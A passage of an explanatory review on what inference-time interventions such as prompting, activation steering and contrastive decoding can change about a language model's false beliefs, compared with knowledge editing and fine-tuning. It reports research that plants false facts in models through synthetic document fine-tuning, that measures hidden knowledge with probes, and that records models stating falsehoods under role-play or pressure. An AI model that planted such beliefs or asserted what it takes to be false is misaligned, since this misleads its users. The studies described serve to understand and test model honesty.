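# What inference-time interventions can and cannot change about a model's beliefs

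## What is a false belief in a language model, and where can one intervene?

A language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next word is and choosing one word after another. It can answer questions, write code or hold a conversation, but some of its answers are false. Developers can correct them by training the model further or by intervening while it runs. An inference-time intervention is any change that someone makes while a trained model runs, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Examples include rewording the question, adding a vector to the model's internal state, and adjusting its output probabilities.

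How much an inference-time intervention can achieve depends on why the model's answer was false. Suppose a model is asked how hot the oven should be for a cake and replies "Cakes bake at 450°F", when the usual figure is 350°F. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted this error in a model in *Believe It or Not*. A model could also give this answer because it never learned anything about baking, or because it is playing a part even though it has the right figure stored.

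### From prompt to answer

The models discussed here are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as a running total, in which every layer adds something to the vector at each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

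A layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so that in "Cakes bake at" the vector for "at" comes to carry something about cakes. A feed-forward network, or MLP, then works on each position separately. For position $i$ and layer $l$,

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l}),$$

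where $X_{\le i}$ stands for the vectors at position $i$ and all earlier ones.

Many researchers interpret the feed-forward network as a store of keys and values. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a paper on a tool for locating and editing stored facts, sets out this interpretation. In its simplest version, each neuron has a key, which is a pattern it responds to, and a value, which is a vector it adds to the residual stream when that pattern appears. For example, a neuron with a key for baking cakes might add a vector that favours "350". This greatly simplifies how a real model stores the fact, but it explains why knowledge editing targets the feed-forward network's matrices.

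After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities: $p(v) = e^{z_v} / \sum_w e^{z_w}$. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "350" scores 2 points above "450", it is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. Adding 3 points to "450" reverses the order, making it about 2.7 times as probable as "350". The program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

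Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector that a researcher adds at a middle layer carries forward through the later layers and can change the final logits. A researcher can also apply the unembedding matrix to the stream at a middle layer to see which tokens score highest there.

The matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same across runs. The vectors in the residual stream are activations, which the model computes anew for each prompt. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a standard transformer therefore has no memory between runs. It can use new information from a prompt throughout a conversation, but doing so doesn't change the weights.

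### Where each method acts

Prompting changes only the model's input text. To make a model assert a false fact this way, Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation), each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best.

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations during inference: $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, obtained $v$ by averaging a model's activations after correct answers and subtracting the average after incorrect ones. They added it only at the last token of the answer. Contrastive decoding works on the output probabilities instead of the activations. It takes two predictions for the next token, one from a stronger or better informed source than the other, and chooses a token based on the difference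 between them.

Knowledge editing and fine-tuning are not inference-time methods, because they alter the weights before the run begins. They are included here for comparison, to show what changing the model itself can do. Knowledge editing computes a small change to chosen weights, meant to replace one stored fact. AlphaEdit, the editing method that Slocum and colleagues used, takes a subject, an old object and a new object, such as "The optimal temperature for cake baking is", 350F and 450F. Their fine-tuning method was synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). A language model writes 40,000 documents, such as textbooks and news articles, as if the false claim were true, and the target model trains on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

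| Method | What it changes | When | What is left after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the input text | at the start of a run | nothing |
| Activation steering | activations at chosen layers and positions | during the run | nothing |
| Contrastive decoding | next-token probabilities | at each output step | nothing |
| Knowledge editing | a few chosen weights | before the run | the edit, in every later run |
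| Synthetic document fine-tuning | weights, without a chosen target | before the run | the training, in every later run |

### What it means for a model to believe something

Under a functional definition, a model believes a claim if it relies on the claim across tasks, keeps it under challenge and represents it internally as it represents ordinary truths. This definition makes no claim about inner experience. Slocum and colleagues call the extent to which a claim meets these conditions its belief depth. To test generality, they check whether the model uses the claim where it matters only indirectly, for example when writing code for a smart oven. To test robustness, they check whether the model maintains the claim after long reasoning or against an opponent who argues that it is false. To test internal representation, they check whether the activations for the claim resemble those for ordinary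 truths. A falsehood that passes all three tests is an entrenched false belief.

The internal test can use a linear probe, a simple classifier that is trained to predict a property, such as truth, from activations. A truth direction is a direction in activation space that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with a two-dimensional plot in which each dot is a sentence. The true sentences cluster on one side and the false ones on the other, and the truth direction is an arrow from the false cluster to the true one.

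Robustness has to be a matter of degree, because models do not hold even plain truths unconditionally. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk sixteen models, eight from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, out of facts such as 2 + 2 = 4. They used only social pressure and general scepticism, without offering evidence against the facts. Some of the earlier models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the researchers established that user and model were friends and that friends trust each other. Some newer models resisted longer, but no fact held up against every approach the researchers tried. A falsehood about cakes is therefore robust enough to count as a belief if it is about as hard to dislodge as the truths around it.

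The functional view of belief gives a reason to use the word here. Its best-known defence is *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981). One can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett called this last strategy the intentional stance, and argued that any system whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense. On his view, nothing beyond the success of these predictions could confirm that the system has beliefs.

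Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the idea into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For every case they put 16 differently worded questions, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then asked whether one number per case, a degree of belief $z$, could account for all the answers. The model they fitted is deliberately rigid. For a yes-or-no decision $j$,

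$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

so a higher degree of belief can only make the action more likely. With $z$ estimated from some of a capable model's answers, they could predict its other answers with a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Weaker models scored much lower. The questions all concerned uncertain matters with two possible outcomes, so this is only indirect evidence about settled facts like oven temperatures. Still, it is what Dennett's view would lead one to look for, and it was not guaranteed to turn up.

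In the same experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from which stretch of reasoning preceded them. What one would call the model's belief therefore depends partly on the weights and partly on the particular run. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the related concern that a change of context easily alters a model's beliefs, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an invitation to play a role. An intervention could change what the model treats as true in one run without making the weights any less likely to produce "450" in the next.

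Herrmann and Levinstein would rather not rest the case on behaviour. It is unclear whether a model has preferences, and nobody can pay it for winning a bet, whereas its activations are open to inspection. They look instead for an internal representation that does the work of belief, and set four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer.
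- Coherence: it respects negation and "and", and does not change when a sentence is merely rephrased.
- Uniformity: one way of decoding it works across subjects.
- Use: the model draws on it when producing its output.

A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it detects a model's beliefs. In earlier work, probes that scored above 80 per cent on common facts fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when negated sentences were added to the test. A probe that marks both "Cakes bake at 350°F" and "Cakes do not bake at 350°F" as true is detecting something other than what the model takes to be true.

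The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about whether a model has a belief. If belief is an internal representation, a model without one has no belief, however predictable its behaviour, whereas Dennett's view does not require the representation. The three tests of belief depth draw on both approaches, since generality and robustness concern behaviour and the remaining test concerns the model's internals. Using both seems sensible, but it leaves open what to conclude when behaviour and probe results disagree. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) also acknowledge in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that a truth probe may instead be tracking coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text.

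### If the sceptics are right

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a bare language model does not really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, clarifies that this was a point about when the word "belief" is apt, not a metaphysical claim. The word fits better as systems gain the means to look things up, run code, or check their physical surroundings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that a model's outputs mean nothing until a reader supplies a meaning. A speaker's intention settles whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they argue that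 models have no such intentions and not even implicit beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that those who argue from sequence prediction confuse a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but they still track the truth in many matters because this helps them reproduce. A model trained only to predict text might likewise represent what is true because doing so helps it predict well. This reply seems right, but it does not answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye, whose objection is about reference and intention, which Herrmann and Levinstein set aside.

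Most of what matters for correcting false answers still holds. We can measure how probable a given prompt makes "450", check whether the figure turns up in oven code, and test whether a classifier can separate the activations. We can also distinguish what lasts in the weights from what lasts for one run. The difference between stored and missing knowledge remains too, at least for Shanahan, who allows that a model can store knowledge as an encyclopedia does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reject even that, and speak only of weights that dispose a model to output certain strings, which readers then take to be about cakes. But they accept that people learn things from those strings, and presumably people can pick up errors from them as well.

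We could no longer describe the model as lying. Instead of saying "the model knows it is 350 and hides it", we could say only that its activations distinguish 350 from 450 and its output does not reflect that distinction.

### Four causes of one wrong sentence

The fact may never have been in the weights. A model whose training text contained almost nothing about baking still has to assign probability to some tokens, and "450" is a common number near the word "oven". Its answer would probably vary with the context. It might change to 400 or 325 when the question is reworded, and the smart-oven code might use yet another number.

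A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it. Yang and Jia collected such errors by asking models to name, for example, a politician born in New York City, then separately asking the same model where each wrongly named person was born. They kept the wrong answers that the model's own replies contradicted. In the cake example, a long conversation about pizza that mentions many high temperatures might lead a model to answer "450" for a sponge cake, even though it answers "350" in a fresh conversation.

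A model can also have the truth available and withhold it. A model playing Aristotle will deny that the Earth orbits the Sun. Sturgeon and colleagues induced 15 historical personas, ten named figures and five general types, and found that role-play prompts changed what the model said but had little effect on how it represented truth internally. A system prompt that casts the model as a careless baker could likewise make it answer "450", and it would answer "350" again once the role ended. However, Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary truth probes classified false claims as true when a system prompt argued for them, although the models often dropped the claims when challenged. The results may differ because assigning a role is different from arguing for a fact.

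Finally, the weights may store the falsehood in place of the truth. Slocum and colleagues set out to produce this with SDF, using the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F. Their model used that temperature in practical tasks, and when it estimated a bakery's maintenance budget, it assumed the ovens ran that hot. Dennett observed that false beliefs develop against a background of true ones, and the method used here supports him. The researchers first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which cakes do bake at 450°F, with background and consequences, then trained the model on documents generated from that description rather than on the bare claim.

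These causes call for different remedies. If recall failed or the model withheld the answer, elicitation may be enough, meaning any way of getting a model to use or state knowledge already stored in its weights. Missing knowledge requires installation, which means giving the model information its weights don't hold. A prompt can supply the figure, but it has to do so again on every run. A stored falsehood is a problem for methods that bring out what the model takes to be true, because this model takes 450 to be true.

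## When a model answers falsely, does it hold the truth anyway?

Elicitation can correct a false answer only if the model's weights contain the true one. This is hard to check, because the obvious test is to ask the model, which has just answered falsely. The result also depends on how one asks. In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) gave models lists instead of questions, such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", and let them continue the pattern. Across four open models, now several generations old, long lists of this kind elicited 61 per cent of the facts tested, against 45 per cent for prompts written by people. The weights were the same in both cases, so the models must have stored some of the facts they failed to give under ordinary prompts.

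A better prompt might always draw out a few more facts, so this approach can't determine everything a model has stored. Later researchers have tried to measure a model's stored facts independently of its answers.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as a matter of ranking. They take a question, the right answers to it (often several wordings of one answer) and a set of plausible wrong answers, and pair every right answer with every wrong one. A model's knowledge of the question is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

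$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, $S(q,a)$ is the score of answer $a$ to question $q$, and the bracket equals 1 when the right answer $a$ outscores the wrong answer $\tilde a$ and 0 otherwise.

The score can be external or internal. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it generates the answer, or that it replies "correct" when asked whether the answer is right. An internal score can use the activations, and in this study it came from a linear probe. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher $K$ than every external one.

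Suppose a model has one right answer and four wrong ones to choose from for the oven temperature, with these invented scores:

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 350°F (right) | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 450°F | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 400°F | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 375°F | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 325°F | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The correct answer, 350, ranks above only one of the four wrong answers, 325, by generation probability, so external knowledge is 1/4. The probe scores 350 higher than all four, so internal knowledge is 4/4. This model would usually answer 450, although its activations contain enough information to identify 350.

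Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The probe ranked both acceptable answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones. It therefore ordered all eight pairs of right and wrong answers correctly, for an internal knowledge score of 8/8, compared with 3/8 for generation probability. But the probe scored "Volvo Buses" at only 0.465, and "Volvo" at 0.080 was just ahead of "BMW Group" at 0.065. Perfect knowledge here means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and the probe may still give every answer less than an even chance of being right.

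The full experiment covered about 1,700 questions on four relations that are hard to guess: who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had a larger model grade them, and added the correct answer by hand if it had not come up. In all twelve combinations of model and relation, measured knowledge was higher with the probe than with the best external score. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, equivalent to an internal $K$ of 0.7 where the best external score gave 0.5. The gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

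For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure falls to 7.2 per cent when counting only questions where no other wording of the right answer came up and the model gave it a probability below 1 per cent. Sampling more answers and choosing among them would do little for such questions.

In the same experiment, the researchers made sure the right answer was among the candidates and used the probe to select one. It selected correctly for 32 per cent of the questions, compared with 21 per cent for the models' ordinary answers. The probe still selected a false answer for roughly two thirds of these obscure questions, which suggests that the models lacked the knowledge to answer many of them. A better probe might find more hidden knowledge, but on this evidence it accounts for a minority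 of the errors.

### What the probe may be picking up

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it could learn something about correctness that the model doesn't know. For instance, it might learn that spouses usually come from the same country. To guard against simple memorization, Gekhman and colleagues removed any overlap between the facts used for training and those used for testing. They also found that 1,000 training questions worked almost as well as 2,000, which would be surprising if the probe were steadily accumulating facts. The probe could still learn general patterns like the one about spouses, but it can use them only if the activations already represent where people come from.

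Two properties may also coincide throughout a probe's training examples, so that no one can tell which one the probe has learned. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) prompted a model with a secret value, 0 or 1, which it was supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the expected answer were always the same. A probe trained only on ally conversations ranked the true value almost perfectly backwards when tested on rival conversations, with an AUROC (the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.006. The true value could still be read from the same activations, on which a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the first probe's failure did not show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

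*Inside-Out* has a similar ambiguity. It trained its probe only on questions that the model answered correctly, using the model's own answer as the right example and a less typical sample as the wrong one. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise the model's likely answer instead of the correct one. This can't explain the main result, though, because such a probe would favour the model's own errors on the test questions and could hardly rank first an answer that the model never gave in 1,000 attempts.

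The finding may still hold only for plainly worded questions. The definition of $K$ calls for an average over many phrasings, but the experiment used one phrasing per question to save computation. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on true and false statements altered by typos, negation, inverted word order or translation into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a poor result would reflect the model's representations and not just a probe applied to text unlike its training data. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes separated simple true and false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96 in the original wording. Separation then fell steadily as the text became less like ordinary training text, even for questions that the model answered correctly in a standard test. A change of format does not always do this much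 damage. Sturgeon and colleagues applied a truth probe trained on plain text to statements in chat format, and it still reached 0.92 on one model and 0.99 on another.

These results don't establish that the model uses the information. Herrmann and Levinstein count use among their requirements for a belief, and a probe can succeed on activations that the later layers don't use. Jayabahu has the same reservation about his own result, where the probe may only have read a copy of the value stated in the prompt. I therefore take the 40 per cent gap as good evidence that true answers are often available in the activations of small models, and weaker evidence that those models believe them.

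### Facts that a model stores but does not recall

Probes require access to a model's activations, which the companies behind the largest models do not give to outsiders. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that needs only the model's answers. The paper distinguishes encoding, meaning that the weights store a fact, from recall, meaning that the model can produce it when asked. It tests encoding by recreating the context in which the fact probably appeared in training. The model receives the opening of a Wikipedia article, about 100 words long, which stops just before the fact.

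One article describes the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of Friends Again formed "along with bassist". If the model continues with "Bobby Paterson", it has encoded the fact. Chat models don't always continue a text as expected, so a second version of the test keeps the passage but ends with a question. To test recall, the researchers remove the passage and ask four questions, two about who the bassist was and two in reverse, about which band Paterson formed with the three others.

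A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either encoding test, and as known only if it passes all four recall questions. The model passes a test or question if more than half of its gradable answers, out of eight attempts, are right. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent of them without thinking (generating text to work towards an answer before giving it). With thinking, they still failed to recall 11 to 12 per cent. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so these percentages may no longer hold for their best systems.

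Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 85 per cent from the popular pages but only 63 per cent from the obscure ones. Reverse questions were also harder for nearly all the models, but this disadvantage disappeared when the models had four answers to choose from. A model that can't name the band when given the bassist can often pick it from a list, which suggests that it has encoded the connection.

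The long passage may help the models guess. To limit this, Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess and switched thinking off for the encoding tests, so that a model could not reason its way to an answer. The passage alone evidently doesn't give the answers away, because the smallest model tested, Gemma 3 1B, failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts. But a large model guesses better than a small one from the same clues, and this may account for some of the 95 to 98 per cent. The scoring also widens the gap between encoding and recall, because one success in two tests counts as encoding, while one failure in four counts against recall. GPT-5 would therefore fail less often on a single plain question than the headline figure implies.

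The effect of thinking is a better reason to believe that the facts are stored. In models trained to use it, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. We would expect a smaller difference if thinking worked mainly by helping models guess. Thinking also led the models to give the right answer in a larger share of attempts, so it did not merely produce more varied answers that included the right one more often.

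Thinking changes no weights, so switching it on is an inference-time intervention and a fairly pure form of elicitation. But its effect may depend on the model having been trained to think. Calderon and colleagues also told Gemma 3 models, which lack this training, to reason step by step. Those with at least 4 billion parameters became more likely to give the right answer at least once, but less likely to give it reliably. The researchers could not separate the effect of training from other differences between the model families.

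### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

A model can also fail to use what it knows after it has written something false. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

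Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's text}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's text}}$$

Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5 per cent across 14 open models without training in extended reasoning, meaning that they recovered from errors in their own text that much less often than from the same errors in a user's text. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in a user's text would recover from about 28 of them in its own. The errors ranged from trivial sums to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions.

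Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. After an error in its own text, Qwen3-32B with thinking switched off reached the right answer in 4.5 per cent of cases without the added word and 79 per cent with it. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, because the typical example in ordinary instruction datasets contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that signals a correction. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples, many with such corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent.

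These errors were planted, though, and the models would rarely have made most of them unprompted. When Tsui collected errors that models had made themselves and showed them to the models in a user's message, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. That is a lower limit on how often the models had the knowledge to do better, because a model may miss a user's error that it could have recognised. Even so, it is far below what the 64.5 per cent might suggest. Models often go along with falsehoods they can recognise, but they don't recognise most of their own falsehoods, even when a user states them.

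### Confident errors and popular misconceptions

A model's confidence does not reliably show which errors come from a lack of knowledge. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sorted errors by knowledge and certainty in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked again with a different introduction. The models now answered wrongly on 3 to 14 per cent of the known facts, even when the new introduction asked for accuracy. Gemma 2 9B, which had correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, answered "pentagon" after an instruction to be fully correct and factual. In 9 to 43 per cent of the errors on known facts, the model was highly certain of the wrong answer.

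Simhi and colleagues then checked how they had sorted the errors by using activation steering, which should help only if the model has stored the fact. Steering corrected 13 to 21 per cent of errors on known facts and 5 to 7 per cent of errors on facts that the model had got wrong six times out of six. It may have worked on some of the second group because a model can get a fact wrong six times despite having stored it. *Inside-Out* found cases where a probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

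*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found the same problem with confidence in more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The confidence a model reports does not reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones. At a low reasoning setting, DeepSeek reported nearly the same average confidence for both. One explanation, from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), is that most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so developers end up with models that guess. If so, a model that confidently answers "450°F" may only be guessing.

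A model is more likely to have learned popular misconceptions, because its training text repeats them. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models whether 50 such claims were true, including the claim that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8 per cent, Llama 3.3 accepted 22 per cent and GPT-4o accepted 24 per cent. In two earlier sets of results, people had accepted 51 and 63 per cent. A few items are debatable as worded, such as the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatise and harm people, so accepting them may not be an error. All four models date from mid-2025 or before, and current ones may do better.

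Koopman and Zuccon also had each model write a passage explaining why a claim was a myth, then gave it that passage and asked again. Acceptance fell to zero for every model except GPT-4o, which still accepted 8 per cent. They conclude that the models had the knowledge to refute the myths all along. But reading its own defence of the myths could also make a model accept more of them, and Gemini's acceptance rose from 8 to 51 per cent. Only Llama 4 still rejected nearly all of them, accepting 4 per cent. The weights evidently contain material for both sides, and which side a model endorsed depended largely on the passage in the prompt. By the test of robustness, most of these models believed neither the myths nor the truth very firmly.

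None of these studies counts entrenched false beliefs, and their measures could easily misclassify one. Suppose training has replaced 350 with 450 in the earlier example, and the probe now ranks 450 first and 350 second. The right answer still ranks above three of the four wrong ones, so $K$ is 3/4, and the model appears to know most of what it should. In Calderon and colleagues' test, the model might still give "350" when prompted with a passage from an old cookbook, but "450" in response to every plain question. The test would then classify the fact as stored but not recalled, although the model had learned a competing falsehood. Simhi and colleagues mention memorised misinformation as one source of confident error, but they group it with confident invention. Distinguishing the two would require the tests of belief depth.

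## Can activation steering correct a false answer?

Activation steering can correct some false answers when the model has the truth stored, but it does so unreliably. There is little evidence that it can supply a fact the model never learned. Researchers have had very different results with popular misconceptions, trivia questions and topics that a model's developers trained it to censor.

### How to build a steering vector

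The usual recipe starts with a set of true statements and a set of false ones, such as "Cakes bake at 350°F" and "Cakes bake at 450°F", along with pairs on many other subjects. A researcher runs the model on each statement and records the activations at one place in the network, often at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole statement. The steering vector is the average over the true statements minus the average over the false ones:

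$$v = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{s\in T} h(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{s\in F} h(s)$$

Here $T$ and $F$ are the sets of true and false statements, and $h(s)$ is the activation recorded for statement $s$.

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one that tracks truth and one that tracks how much the text is about baking. If the true statements average (3, 5) and the false ones (1, 5), the vector is (2, 0). The baking number cancels because it has the same average in both sets. Real activations have thousands of numbers, which don't each track a single property. If the true statements are also longer or more cautious than the false ones, the vector will include that difference too.

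The researcher then chooses which layers to steer. One way is to train a linear probe at every layer and pick the layers where it best separates true statements from false ones. Another is to try a few layers on practice questions and keep the one that gives the best answers. As the model writes its reply, the researcher adds the vector $v$ to the layer's activation $h$, usually at every token: $h' = h + \alpha v$. The strength $\alpha$ also needs tuning, because the text becomes incoherent if it is too large and doesn't change if it is too small.

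Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, gave the best-known version of this method, called ITI. They worked on attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer and that each bring in their own information from earlier tokens. LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, has 1,024 of them. Li and colleagues trained a probe on every head, chose the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate, and shifted the output of each one:

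$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \sum_h Q_l^h\left(\text{Att}_l^h(x^l) + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\right)$$

In this formula, $\theta_l^h$ is the truth direction for head $h$ in layer $l$, and is zero for heads they didn't choose. The factor $\sigma_l^h$ measures how much that head's activations normally vary along the direction, and $Q_l^h$ maps the head's output back into the residual stream. They also tried the direction the probe had learned, but the difference of means worked better.

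The added term $\alpha\sigma\theta$ does not depend on the prompt. For each layer, it adds up to one constant vector, whether the question is about cakes or medieval history. A developer could write that constant into the model's weights in advance, and the model would behave just as it does under ITI.

Li and colleagues had good reason to expect activation steering to correct false answers. Their forum post presenting *Inference-Time Intervention* reported that the best probes distinguished true answers from false ones with about 83 per cent accuracy, while the model's own answers were right only 30 per cent of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable, because random guessing would give a probe about 50 per cent accuracy, whereas a model writing an answer can go wrong in many ways. But the gap suggested that the model had information about truth that its answers didn't reflect.

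### What improved on TruthfulQA

In the best-known test of ITI, it raised the TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. Both the model and the benchmark are now old, but people still usually cite this result as evidence that steering makes models truthful. Whether it supports that conclusion depends on what the score measures.

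TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that people, and models trained on their writing, are prone to answer with a misconception. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful. In the forum post's illustration of ITI, the two reference answers are that scholars thought the Earth was round and that the speaker has no comment. A model could therefore be 100 per cent truthful by never answering. To keep that from earning full marks, the main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model that always declined would score zero.

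The two parts of the score give an estimate of how much of Alpaca's gain came from uninformative answers. Its share of truthful answers rose from 32.7 to 66.6 per cent. Dividing the combined score by the truthful share gives the share of informative answers, which was about 99 per cent before steering and 98 per cent after it. Uninformative answers can therefore account for only about 2 of the 34 points. Vicuna, another model derived from LLaMA, gave uninformative answers more often after steering. Its truthful share rose from 55.6 to 88.6 per cent and its combined score from 51.5 to 74.0, so its share of informative answers fell from about 93 to about 84 per cent. New uninformative answers may account for up to 9 of its 33 points.

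So most of the gain came from replies with some content. But a reply can count as informative on TruthfulQA without stating any particular fact. For example, a model gets full credit for saying that nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. That reply rejects the popular claim that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, but a model could produce many replies like it by becoming more sceptical in general, without recalling anything about joints. Such scepticism scores well on the benchmark because so many of its questions contain a false assumption.

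The multiple-choice version of the test makes this reading more plausible. The model writes nothing, and is scored on whether it gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones. Steering raised Alpaca's score on this version from 27.8 to 31.9 per cent, while doubling its score for written answers. If steering had helped the model recall the correct facts, we would expect a larger improvement on multiple choice too. A good part of the 34 points probably comes from withdrawn falsehoods rather than recalled facts, though the exact split can't be determined from the published scores.

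TruthfulQA also can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the truth from one that knows it and says something else. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) addresses this problem by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says it believes without that pressure, so a model can be wrong and still count as honest. Larger models scored higher for accuracy on this test but not for honesty. Representation engineering, the family of methods that includes steering, did make models more honest. Steering looks much better suited to making models honest than to making them accurate.

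### Trivia questions

Trivia is a harder test for steering than misconceptions are, because the model has to produce a name, a date or a place, and a sceptical reply doesn't count as correct. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters, 500 general-knowledge questions each from the TriviaQA dataset and collected the ones each model got wrong. They then computed the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers and added it to the residual stream at six strengths, three in each direction, with the largest equal to three standard deviations of the activations.

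Steering didn't correct a single false answer in any of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength. Moving the intervention to the last layer didn't change this result, and neither did sampling answers instead of always taking the most probable token.

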